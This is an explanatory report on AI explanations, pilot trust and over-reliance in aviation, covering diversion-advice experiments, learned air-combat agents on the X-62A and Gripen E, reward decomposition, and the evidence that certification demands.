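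Small samples make such a test difficult. If eleven experts each received two unsafe recommendations and rejected them all, the true acceptance rate could still be about 13 per cent, even if the 22 decisions were independent. Errors must also be fairly frequent for an experiment to record enough of them. The 32 controllers in MAHALO's analysis received 576 recommendations, so a system that was wrong once in a thousand times would probably have produced no errors. But if researchers plant an error in every tenth recommendation, controllers may become more suspicious than after months of good advice.

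Longer sessions would reduce this problem, because an error could come after many sound recommendations. Bluebird already has 30-minute exercises and a way for instructors to grade how well a program controls traffic. The same instructors could grade controllers who work with the program's advice, some with the displays and some without.

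## Diversion advice for airline pilots

Researchers gave airline pilots an assistant that recommended airports for a diversion. In one scenario, its top recommendation was deliberately poor. The controller experiments did not include deliberately bad advice.

### Choosing where to land

Zhang, Storath and colleagues, in *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023), describe the failed diversion of Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378 from Crete to Hanover. The landing gear did not fully retract, so the aircraft burned more fuel than planned. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, probably because Vienna suited the airline better. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed short of the runway.

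The researchers interviewed eight experienced pilots about such decisions. All eight mentioned weather, and others added fuel, distance, runways, free parking stands, passenger handling and onward transport to the original destination. Other factors depend on the emergency. If someone has a heart attack, the distance from the airport to a hospital matters. If the landing gear will not come down, the pilot needs to know whether the fire service can lay a carpet of foam. The pilot who gave the landing gear example doubted that any software could cover everything.

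When time is short, pilots mostly check whether the first available airport is adequate. Many European airlines want them to follow FOR-DEC when they have more time: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. The dash marks a pause before the decision.

Zhang and colleagues showed the pilots two mock-ups. In the first, the pilot sets criteria, such as landing within 40 minutes with a crosswind below 15 knots. The software then ranks the airports and colours each value to show whether it meets the limit. The pilot gets a recommendation with reasons and has to work backwards from it to check it. The second runs throughout the flight and flags individual problems, such as a storm on the way to one airport, without ranking the airports. It gives a short reason when the pilot taps a warning. The pilot can use it to prepare a plan before anything goes wrong.

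Five pilots preferred the ranking and two the warnings, partly because the ranking looked less cluttered. Five would have liked both. Seven said they would need to be able to rely on such a system, and they did not want to wonder whether it was correct during an emergency. Yet six said they would double-check its advice, and five would make their own decision first. Calibrated trust requires some of the judgement that these pilots wanted to avoid. The pilots had only watched a demonstration, so their answers describe how they expected to behave.

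### Thirty-two pilots and a crowded airport

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) then built four working versions of the assistant and tested them with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. All but two were first officers, and their median experience was 2,500 flight hours. Each pilot flew alone in a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320, with the assistant on a tablet. Eight pilots used each version. The baseline version showed a plain table of airports and no AI advice.

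The recommendations came from a hand-tuned formula instead of a trained network:

airport score = Σₖ wₖ × sₖ

Each s is a score for one criterion, such as fuel remaining or crosswind, and each w is its weight. Missing a limit lowers an airport's score more than exceeding it by the same amount raises the score. Yellow and red marks in the table showed which limits an airport barely met or missed. Zhang and colleagues argue that the large number of criteria makes the result as hard for people to trace as a neural network's output. The experiment is therefore a fair test of how pilots respond to opaque advice, but it cannot test explanations of a learned model.

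In the first scenario, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose the recommended airport, Paris Charles de Gaulle. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the software recommended Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer than Faro in Portugal. Casablanca was chosen by 31 pilots, including seven of the eight with no AI advice. The researchers had expected more resistance because pilots in an earlier focus group preferred to stay in Europe. Agreeing with the software here was not over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice.

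The third scenario tested whether pilots relied too heavily on the software. A power failure closed Hamburg about an hour before landing, and the software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. Other aircraft bound for Hamburg would also divert there, and Hanover had filled up in the real event behind the scenario. The software had no traffic data, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table. They counted pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic as over-reliant.

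| Version | Normal flight | Emergency | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Plain table | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Ranking and coloured marks | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Coloured marks | Coloured marks | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | Coloured marks | Ranking and coloured marks | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

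The difference between recommendations and the baseline was statistically significant (p = 0.02, one-sided). The evidence that continuous support reverses the harm is much weaker. The same test comparing the six pilots who had only recommendations with the three who had both gives a p-value of about 0.16, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

Every recommendation came with coloured marks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of its explanation. It does show that the explanation was not enough. The marks correctly showed which limits each airport met, but there was no column for traffic, which was the problem at Hanover. Even a completely accurate explanation covers only what the software used, so pilots have to think of any missing factor themselves. Only two of the pilots given recommendations thought of traffic, and both were among the three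 who ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options.

Berlin was a good choice, but its runway was slightly wet and the software marked the braking conditions in red. Pilots using the baseline dismissed the wet runway with a brief comment or did not mention it. Many pilots who saw the red marks found them hard to ignore, even though they too considered the braking conditions acceptable. One pilot using continuous support said the red had prompted them to look at Hanover.

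Each pilot received only one clearly poor recommendation, always after two reasonable ones. This is realistic because a useful product would be right most of the time, but it leaves only eight relevant decisions for each version. Airliners also have two pilots, and the second pilot might have mentioned the traffic.

### Decision times

After the engine failure, pilots decided sooner with every AI version than with the baseline, by an average of 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 with continuous support and 119 with both. The 85-second difference was not quite significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.066). After the heart attack, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but this difference was not significant either. When Hamburg closed, pilots were under no time pressure, and decision times did not differ significantly between versions.

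Pilots were no faster with recommendations alone than with continuous support in any scenario. Zhang and colleagues think this is because a pilot who sees an unexpected suggestion has to spend time checking it. Several pilots with continuous support had already settled on Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so a matching recommendation confirmed their plan.

Such preparation did not always help. The pilots spent several minutes dealing with the failed engine, and by then the aircraft had moved and they had to reorient themselves. Before Hamburg closed, most had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, but they ended up needing a convenient airport near the destination.

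### What pilots wanted explained

Seventeen of the 32 pilots wanted to know exactly what the software had taken into account. They asked, for example, whether the flight time included the approach and whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted the criteria. A clear label could answer most of these questions without any explanation method. The pilots in the earlier interviews similarly wanted the reasons for an evaluation, the age of the data and a link to the original weather report, but none asked how the system worked.

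Some pilots questioned a recommendation by relaxing or removing criteria to see whether their preferred airport would rise in the ranking, in effect producing their own counterfactual explanations. One pilot could not get the software to recommend their preferred airport and began to reconsider the choice. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* describes another cockpit assistant that also involves negotiation. Six pilots evaluated three kinds of assistance, in which the pilot states a goal, such as passenger comfort or airline profit, and the software looks for a suitable route.

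Seventeen pilots in the experiment found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Thirty valued having the information in one place, which even the baseline provided. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) uses the experiment to argue that software should help people with the hardest parts of a decision instead of giving them a complete answer. For diversions, the hardest part was gathering the information.

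Several pilots suggested hiding the recommendation until the crew had reached its own decision. One compared this to the good practice of a captain keeping quiet about a preferred airport so that the first officer can give an independent opinion.

### Over-reliance outside aviation

Larger experiments can separate the effect of advice from the effect of explanation, though with easier tasks and less expert participants. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 online workers either to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants saw the AI's answer and a confidence score, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a short argument.

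On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People working with the AI were right 89 per cent of the time when they saw only its confidence score and 88 per cent when they saw an explanation of its answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence scores on any of the three tasks. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the losses when it was wrong largely cancelled out the gains when it was right.

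Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, people who saw an explanation did about 5 per cent better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the AI's mistakes on these reviews obvious and learned to rely on it less. Hanover's traffic problem, by contrast, was not obvious from the table.

Later results are mixed but do not overturn the main finding. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance, meaning accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 per cent) than without them (40.0 per cent). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the AI's explanations more often reported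 relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. These correlations are weak, and people who already distrust a system may be more likely to look at the evidence.

### When accepting more advice improves decisions

Explanations that make pilots more likely to accept both right and wrong advice can still improve decisions overall. In an example with invented figures, an adviser makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. Explanations raise pilots' acceptance of the right ones from 80 to 90 per cent and of the wrong ones from 40 to 70 per cent, so pilots accept 90 more right recommendations and 30 more wrong ones.

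The effect depends on how well pilots choose when they reject the advice. If q is the chance that they then pick a good airport,

change in good decisions = 90 × (1 − q) − 30 × q

The first term is the number of pilots who would have rejected correct advice and chosen badly, and the second is the number who would have rejected wrong advice and chosen well.

| Chance of a good choice after rejecting advice (q) | Good decisions without explanations | Good decisions with explanations | Change |
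|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 840 | 870 | +30 |
| 75% | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| 90% | 936 | 918 | −18 |

The same explanation helps weak decision makers and harms strong ones. In the first row, pilots would do better still by accepting every recommendation, which would give 900 good decisions. Bansal and colleagues found this pattern in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In those studies, the AI was more accurate than the people, and the explanations brought their performance closer to the AI's without helping them spot its errors.

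For any adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time, explanations improve decisions only if

(rise in acceptance of wrong advice) / (rise in acceptance of right advice) < 9 × (1 − q) / q

If pilots are as accurate as the adviser (q = 0.9), the limit is 1, so acceptance of wrong advice must rise by less than acceptance of right advice. In the Hamburg scenario, seven of the eight pilots without AI advice avoided the trap, so q was high where the advice was poor. But the researchers designed that scenario around a gap in the software, so it is not a good guide to q in general.

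The calculation also treats all bad decisions as equally harmful. In the first row of the table, explanations prevent 45 bad decisions in which pilots reject right advice and add 15 in which they accept wrong advice. If the second kind is more than three times as harmful on average, the explanations do more harm than good. This is plausible if rejecting right advice usually means a longer bus journey for the passengers, while accepting wrong advice sometimes means running short of fuel.

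### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and many explanations take about as much effort to check as doing the original task. If so, making checks easier should reduce over-reliance.

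In five studies of over-reliance on AI, 731 people had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The path made no clear difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes. It reduced over-reliance on mazes of 50 by 50 squares, because following a path is much easier than solving a large maze.

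The benefit disappeared when the researchers wrote the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). When they turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

These results show that explanations do not always make people too ready to believe advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) accepts that the theory can account for some failures of explanations, but questions whether it applies to human-AI collaboration in general. Mazes are unusually well suited to explanations, because an unbroken path proves that the exit is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the advice, and that for most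 tasks no kind of explanation makes this easy.

A diversion is somewhere in between. A pilot can quickly check the length of Hanover's runway or the age of its weather report, but neither check shows that Hanover is the best choice. A line reading "traffic and parking not considered" might help more, because the crew could then ask air traffic control. The researchers gave only a general warning about factors outside the table, so pilots had to work out what was missing. Nobody has tested whether naming the missing factors would have changed their decisions.

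Another remedy, which some pilots suggested, is to make people decide before they see the advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such measures made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept right advice. Participants in that study performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. The delay would also be a problem in an emergency. Continuous support might encourage the same independent thinking earlier in the flight, when pilots have time for it.

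Designers could also vary the explanation according to the AI's confidence or the user's trust. Bansal and colleagues showed people the case for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to reduce wrongful rejections without an equal rise in wrongful acceptances. This proposal partly supports EASA's idea that users who trust a system may need less detail, provided that the detail mainly argues for the advice.

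### What aviation professionals say they would accept

In September 2025, EASA published *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025), a survey of how aviation professionals feel about AI. It analysed 231 responses, which EASA had collected by January 2024 through its AI community and online channels. About three-quarters of respondents worked directly with AI systems, so the sample was not typical of the industry. Respondents read eight hypothetical cases and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7.

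The average across all three ratings was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint of 4. EASA reports that about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one case, but the survey's own count is 171 out of 231, or 74 per cent. Either figure suggests more opposition than the answers to individual questions do, because it includes people who accepted seven cases and rejected only one. If a separate random third of respondents had rejected each of the eight cases, about 96 per cent would have rejected at least one.

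The case closest to diversion advice was an assistant that monitors a landing and automatically starts a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the approach and climbs away. The pilot can override it. Half of those who answered would accept this, 34 per cent would not, and the rest had no opinion. 59 per cent had at least some trust that it would be as safe as manual flying, so some people apparently trusted the system without saying they would accept it.

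Their objections help explain the gap. Berlenga sorted the comments on this case into 330 items. The largest groups concerned the AI system and its effects on people. Comments on the system focused on the need for human oversight, and those on people focused on who would be accountable if something went wrong. Only 21 items came under explainability. A better explanation of why the system started a go-around would not settle whether the pilot, the airline or the manufacturer was to blame for a crash.

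Regulators can use stated acceptance to learn which uses people object to and what conditions they would attach. Manufacturers can use it to learn that pilots may resist a product or switch it off. It cannot show whether pilots would catch the product's mistakes, because the survey presented no advice to accept or reject. The two diversion studies involved different pilots, but they suggest how far intentions and behaviour can diverge. Six of the eight pilots interviewed said they would double-check the software, while six of the eight who later received only recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

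## Learned air combat agents and the trust of their pilots

The pilots in the diversion experiments could ignore the software and choose another airport, but a safety pilot on the X-62A, an American test jet, may have only seconds to take over from a machine-learned agent that is already flying the aircraft. The X-62A and Sweden's Gripen E are the best-documented full-size jets to have flown under learned control. Explanation methods played little visible part in preparing either jet for those flights.

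### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. According to DARPA's *ACE*, the programme aims to measure, calibrate, increase and predict human trust in combat autonomy. Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it, because calibration lowers a pilot's trust when the agent is unreliable.

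ACE began with dogfights, in which aircraft manoeuvre against each other within visual range. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains that pilots have to master these before more complicated missions. In August 2020, teams entered agents in a tournament of simulated F-16s, and the winning agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The runner-up had several policies, each trained for one aspect of a fight, and a higher-level policy that switched between them. It also won all five of its fights against a graduate of the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors. An engineer could see which policy was flying at any moment, but not why it made a particular turn.

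In December 2022, four developers (EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory) flew their agents on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the agents fought simulated opponents using simulated weapons, with a safety pilot on board to take control if anything went wrong. The team had no major problems but found some differences between the live flights and the simulations.

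DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the X-62A made 21 test flights for the project between December 2022 and September 2023. Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Frequent changes are sensible for an experimental system, but they mean that the early flights tested different software from the later ones.

In September 2023, the agents fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first in-air tests of their kind. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the agents followed all the training rules. Officials told reporters that the agents "performed well in general" but withheld the win/loss ratio on national security grounds (Breaking Defense, 2024). In May 2024, an AI-controlled F-16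 carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of a crewed jet, according to *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024). The ride was a strong public show of confidence, but a single additional flight provided little evidence of safety.

### The Gripen E and later flights

The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested an agent called Centaur in long-range combat, where aircraft find each other with sensors and fire missiles from beyond visual range. Helsing trained it by reinforcement learning, according to GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing's AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*. A Helsing executive estimated that by its third flight, Centaur had gained the equivalent of about 50 years of a pilot's flying experience in a few hours of simulation.

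TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) gives the fullest account of the three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. On the third, the opponent was a crewed Gripen D. The team varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some runs cut off the data that Centaur would normally receive from command and control. Centaur flew the manoeuvres and told the pilot when to fire the simulated missiles. A safety pilot stood by on all three flights, according to Airframer's *Centaur AI guides Gripen E through autonomous Baltic combat* (2025). A cue to fire is a recommendation, like the advice to divert to Hanover, and by itself does not explain the reason for the shot to the pilot.

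The X-62A flew again in April 2026 with an infrared sensor that detects other aircraft by their heat. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that agents used the live sensor data to make 27 intercepts over eight flights. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026) describes a parallel project that put an outside developer's agent on the jet and tested safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking operating limits set by its users.

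In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot flips a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use a group of these jets to test agents in long-range fights involving several aircraft. The programme manager, James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in war and whether people could trust it.

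### Measuring trust in the cockpit

In the ACE plan, the agent flies the dogfight while the pilot manages the wider battle. A pilot who doesn't trust the agent will keep watching it and neglect the battle, so researchers can look for signs of trust in the pilot's behavior. Test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa with cockpit sensors that recorded their physical responses. According to *Automating Flight Control*, a trade-press report, the agent generated commands that a safety pilot carried out. The report says DARPA was also considering tracking where pilots pointed their heads and how far they flew between disengagements, a measure borrowed from self-driving cars.

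In one live-flight experiment, nine pilots monitored an agent through nine combat scenarios while doing a separate mission task. Researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements, mental workload and performance on the task. These measurements don't depend on pilots remembering after landing how much they trusted the agent, but they are hard to interpret, because a pilot who stops looking at the agent's manoeuvres may trust it or may be too busy to look.

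Disengagement rate is also an ambiguous measure of trust. Suppose an agent makes one dangerous manoeuvre in each of 5 fights out of 100. One pilot takes over in those 5 fights, and another takes over in 5 of the safe ones. Both have the same disengagement rate, but only the first has calibrated trust. Researchers can tell the two apart only if they also record when the agent was wrong.

In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between the agent and their other tasks. The pilots flew real combat manoeuvres with agents that only appeared to be in control. With the system on, trust and task performance rose and workload fell. Better performance is useful in itself, but higher trust is an improvement only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it.

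SoarTech, which worked on trust for ACE, wanted to match each pilot's trust to what the agent could do. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust* reports that the company was also considering how to convey the agent's state and intent through visual or audio cues. In a dogfight, a pilot would probably find a message such as "turning to get behind the target" more useful than a list of the inputs that led to the turn.

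### Explaining a manoeuvre by its expected reward

Reward decomposition, in which the agent estimates the future value of each part of its reward separately, could provide that kind of statement. The estimate for part c is

Q_c(s, a) = expected value of [ r_c(0) + γ × r_c(1) + γ² × r_c(2) + … ]

Here, s is the situation, a is the action, r_c(t) is the reward for part c after t steps, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The estimate assumes that the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. The agent adds up the parts for each action and takes the one with the highest total.

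The parts have to agree about what the aircraft will do next. After each step, training moves each estimate towards

r_c + γ × Q_c(s′, a′)

where s′ is the new situation and a′ is the action with the highest total there. If each part used its own favourite action instead, one estimate might assume that the aircraft would turn towards the target and another that it would speed away, and no aircraft could do both.

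Suppose an agent is behind an enemy aircraft and choosing between two right turns. Its reward has three parts: pointing its nose at the target, staying behind it, and keeping a good distance for firing.

| Part of the reward | Slow down and turn right | Speed up and turn right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing at the target | 6.5 | 4.5 | +2.0 |
| Staying behind it | 5.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| Good distance | 1.5 | 3.0 | −1.5 |
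| Total | 13.0 | 11.5 | +1.5 |

The agent slows down. The last column is a reward difference explanation, which compares two actions part by part. Saulières also describes a more compact version, the minimal sufficient explanation, which lists the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. One advantage is enough here because the gain of 2.0 in pointing exceeds the loss of 1.5 in distance. A display could show "slowing down to keep the nose on the target".

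### Mirror-image fights

*Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent*, a study funded by the defence company BAE Systems, applied the method to simulated fights and argues that it could help with verification and certification. The same researchers extended the work in 2024. One of their earlier agents had performed better in some positions than in the mirror images of those positions. To make decisions easier to interpret, they moved from three dimensions to two and gave a new agent nine actions, such as speeding up while turning left. Pointing at the target and staying behind it each counted for 40 per cent of the reward, and distance for 20 per cent. The agent trained against an aircraft that moved at random.

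In one of the first explanations, the agent was behind the enemy and chose to slow down and turn right, but its estimates for the other actions were almost as high. The researchers had expected a much lower estimate for speeding up, which would have carried the aircraft past the enemy and left it exposed. The estimates also changed suddenly, so a pilot would have struggled to follow them during a fight.

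The researchers therefore averaged each part's share of the total over four kinds of position: offensive, defensive, neutral and head-on. In one set of defensive positions, pointing at the target had the largest share, although a human pilot might care more about getting behind the enemy. The shares also differed between left and right in otherwise identical positions, probably because training had been uneven.

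They then ran two fights from mirror-image starting positions against a target flying straight ahead. The agent turned in both, but closed in during the first and stayed too far away in the second. Twenty seconds into the second fight, the distance estimate was highest for speeding up and turning left, but the estimate for staying behind the target favoured slowing down, and so did the total. The mirrored simulations were enough to reveal the fault, and the decomposition showed which part of the reward was keeping the aircraft too far away. A designer could use this to rebalance the rewards or add training from such positions.

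The average shares are less informative than the comparisons between actions. In the invented table, adding 20 to the "staying behind" estimates for both manoeuvres would make that part of the reward by far the largest, but it would not change the differences between the manoeuvres or the choice. A large share therefore does not show that a part of the reward decided the manoeuvre, especially when the estimates for all actions are close together.

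In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition*, Lemos (2022) at Delft applied the method to pitch control of a simulated Cessna Citation 500. In a small comparison, the controller flew two attitude-control tasks about as well as one without decomposition, but took considerably longer to train. Lemos also introduced "dominant reward" explanations, which give a broader view of the controller than comparing two actions at a time. Lemos wanted to increase acceptance by end users, including pilots and certification bodies, and considered the explanations intuitive, but intuitive explanations may not help a pilot notice a bad command. Mehmeti and colleagues also used reward decomposition for the agent that steered around a no-fly zone, so its use extends beyond flight control and combat.

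### Predicted and actual reward

Reward decomposition has an advantage over SHAP because the agent adds these estimates to make its choice, so nobody has to reconstruct the reasons afterwards. But the estimates are predictions and can be wrong. The 6.5 for pointing at the target is a predicted reward, and the turn may bring more or less.

An engineer can check this by replaying the situation in 100 simulated fights, with the aircraft slowing down, turning right and then following its policy. The average pointing reward might be only 3.0. In that case, the explanation would be faithful to the agent's decision but wrong about what happens in the fight. This could easily happen if the agent trained against random movements and then met a skilled pilot. The check is not conclusive, since the X-62A team found differences between simulated and real flight.

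A single estimate also doesn't show when the reward should arrive. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and perfect pointing earns 1 per step, a steady 0.65 per step gives a total of 0.65 / (1 − 0.9) = 6.5. Perfect pointing for ten steps followed by nothing gives (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9), which is also about 6.5. In the second case the aircraft loses its aim after ten steps, which the pilot would want to know. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) proposes splitting the estimate by time as well, so that people can see when the agent expects each reward.

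The explanation also covers only what the designers rewarded. The two-dimensional fights had no altitude, so the agent's explanation of a manoeuvre could never have included the danger of hitting the ground.

### Reasons to trust the agent

DARPA's announcements of the 2022 and 2026 flights describe test aircraft, safety pilots and repeated testing, but mention no explanation method. The developers may have used one privately to debug their agents. Selmonaj (2025), in *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, tried several explanation methods on simulated agents and considers the lack of explainability a constraint on military use. That lack may well limit deployment, but it did not prevent the test flights.

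The X-62A's test record is the most direct evidence of how the agents behave, but the software kept changing. Even 21 flights of identical software without a dangerous error would be compatible with an error on about 13 per cent of flights, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and the evidence for any one version of the X-62A's software is weaker than that.

Like the fallback table in collision avoidance, flight limits work whether or not anyone understands the agent. But a rule that blocks descent below a set height won't stop the agent from choosing poor tactics above it.

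A safety pilot can catch mistakes that no rule covers, if there is time. At 550 miles an hour, a jet covers about 250 metres every second, so it travels about half a kilometre if the pilot needs two seconds to notice a problem and take over. The limits therefore need to allow for the pilot's reaction time.

ACE held a trust exercise in simulators in January 2023 and planned further trust-calibration flights in the X-62A. A pilot who has watched an agent through dozens of fights can often tell when a turn looks unusual. But a software update can make the pilot's expectations outdated, and a long run of good flights may make the pilot less watchful.

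Explanations might make a pilot's familiarity with an agent a more reliable basis for trust. If developers compared the agent's estimates before and after an update, they could warn pilots where its priorities had changed. In the cockpit, a brief statement of the agent's intent could help the pilot tell an unusual but sound manoeuvre from a mistake. The published flight results do not show whether explanations had either effect.

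### Permission to test

The win/loss ratio would measure the agents' fighting skill more than their safety. To judge safety, outsiders would need to know what the flight limits were, how close the agents came to them, and how pilots' trust compared with the agents' reliability. The official announcements do not include these details. They also omit the rewards used in training, so outside researchers cannot check whether an agent had an incentive to take a particular risk.

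Permission for an experimental flight covers a particular aircraft, crew and test plan. The crew knows that the software may fail and prepares for it, and the team can stop, change the code and fly again. Civil certification has to cover every aircraft of a type, flown by ordinary crews for years in all the conditions it is approved for. A safety pilot watching for the agent's mistakes makes a test flight safer, but the flight is poor evidence of how safe the agent would be without a safety pilot.

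The Gripen E tests came closer to normal operation. Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* (2025) reports that a production-standard aircraft flew them in Swedish civil airspace, and Saab stresses that it needed neither an experimental jet nor a military test range. This suggests that the authorities considered the risk to other traffic acceptable with a pilot ready to take over, but it does not mean that Centaur met the standard for civil aircraft software.

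## What certification requires and explanations do not supply

Civil certifiers need evidence about the system itself when there is no safety pilot to catch the software's mistakes. The Air Current, an aviation news service, defines development assurance as processes that give confidence that a system performs its intended function and has no unacceptable unintended behaviour. An explanation might help establish either, but a certifier can use it only if it supports a definite conclusion.

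### What makes evidence usable

A rule might say that the elevator command must not exceed 10 degrees above 250 knots. Good evidence that a network follows this rule starts with a claim precise enough to be proved false, such as "no command exceeds 10 degrees at any speed from 250 to 350 knots". The developer sets the pass criterion before seeing the results, so a single command of 10.1 degrees is a failure. The developer also states which speeds, heights and aircraft states the evidence covers. Another team that repeats the procedure on the same network should get the same result. Finally, the developer must link the claim to a hazard. Too much elevator at high speed can overload the airframe, and the severity of that outcome determines how strong the evidence must be.

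A SHAP analysis of the same controller might show that airspeed reduced one elevator command by 3 degrees. This is reassuring, because the controller should use less elevator at high speed, but the command could still be 12 degrees. Calculating the SHAP values requires running the network, so the engineer could compare its commands with the limit directly.

| Evidence | What it claims | Pass criterion | Coverage | Repeatability | Link to a hazard |
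|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | Each input's share of one output | None agreed | States examined | Depends on background data and sampling | Engineer must add it |
| Saliency map | Which pixels affect the output most | None agreed | Images examined | Depends on method and settings | Engineer must add it |
| Surrogate tree | The tree imitates the network | Could be a minimum fidelity | States compared | Good if data and settings are fixed | Through properties checked on the tree |
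| Reward decomposition | Which expected rewards favoured an action | None agreed | Situations examined | Good for a frozen network | Only for hazards in the reward |
| Simulation tests | Outputs meet a requirement | Set by the requirement | Cases tested | Good if the cases are recorded | Through the requirement |
| Formal proof | A property holds throughout a stated set | Proved or refuted | Every input in the set | Good | Through the property |

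A pass criterion for saliency maps might require at least 80 per cent of the highlighted area to lie on the runway. To rely on it, a certifier would need evidence that networks that meet the criterion land more safely than networks that do not. The sanity checks described earlier do not provide this evidence, because they test the explanation method and not the network's landings.

Repeatability is easier to achieve. Many explanation methods draw random samples, but a developer can record and reuse them. The result is then repeatable but not necessarily correct, because another equally reasonable choice of background data could give a different explanation.

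The tool that produces the explanations also needs checking. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA proposed that organisations qualify an AI-based tool if they rely on its output for safety without verifying it independently. The same reasoning applies to an explanation tool. If a certifier accepted a network because the tool found no dependence on hangars, a bug in the tool could hide a dangerous fault.

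### How many decisions would inspectors need?

For large aeroplanes, the FAA requires catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which means about one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone can hardly ever establish such a low rate. If a fault has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

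(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

If inspectors examine 10,000 explained decisions and find no fault, they have shown at best that fewer than about 3 decisions in 10,000 are faulty. A flight controller that acts 50 times a second, or 180,000 times an hour, could still issue up to about 54 faulty commands an hour within that limit. Most might be harmless, but the inspection doesn't show which.

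The limit also assumes that the inspectors miss nothing. If they recognise a fault with probability d, it becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

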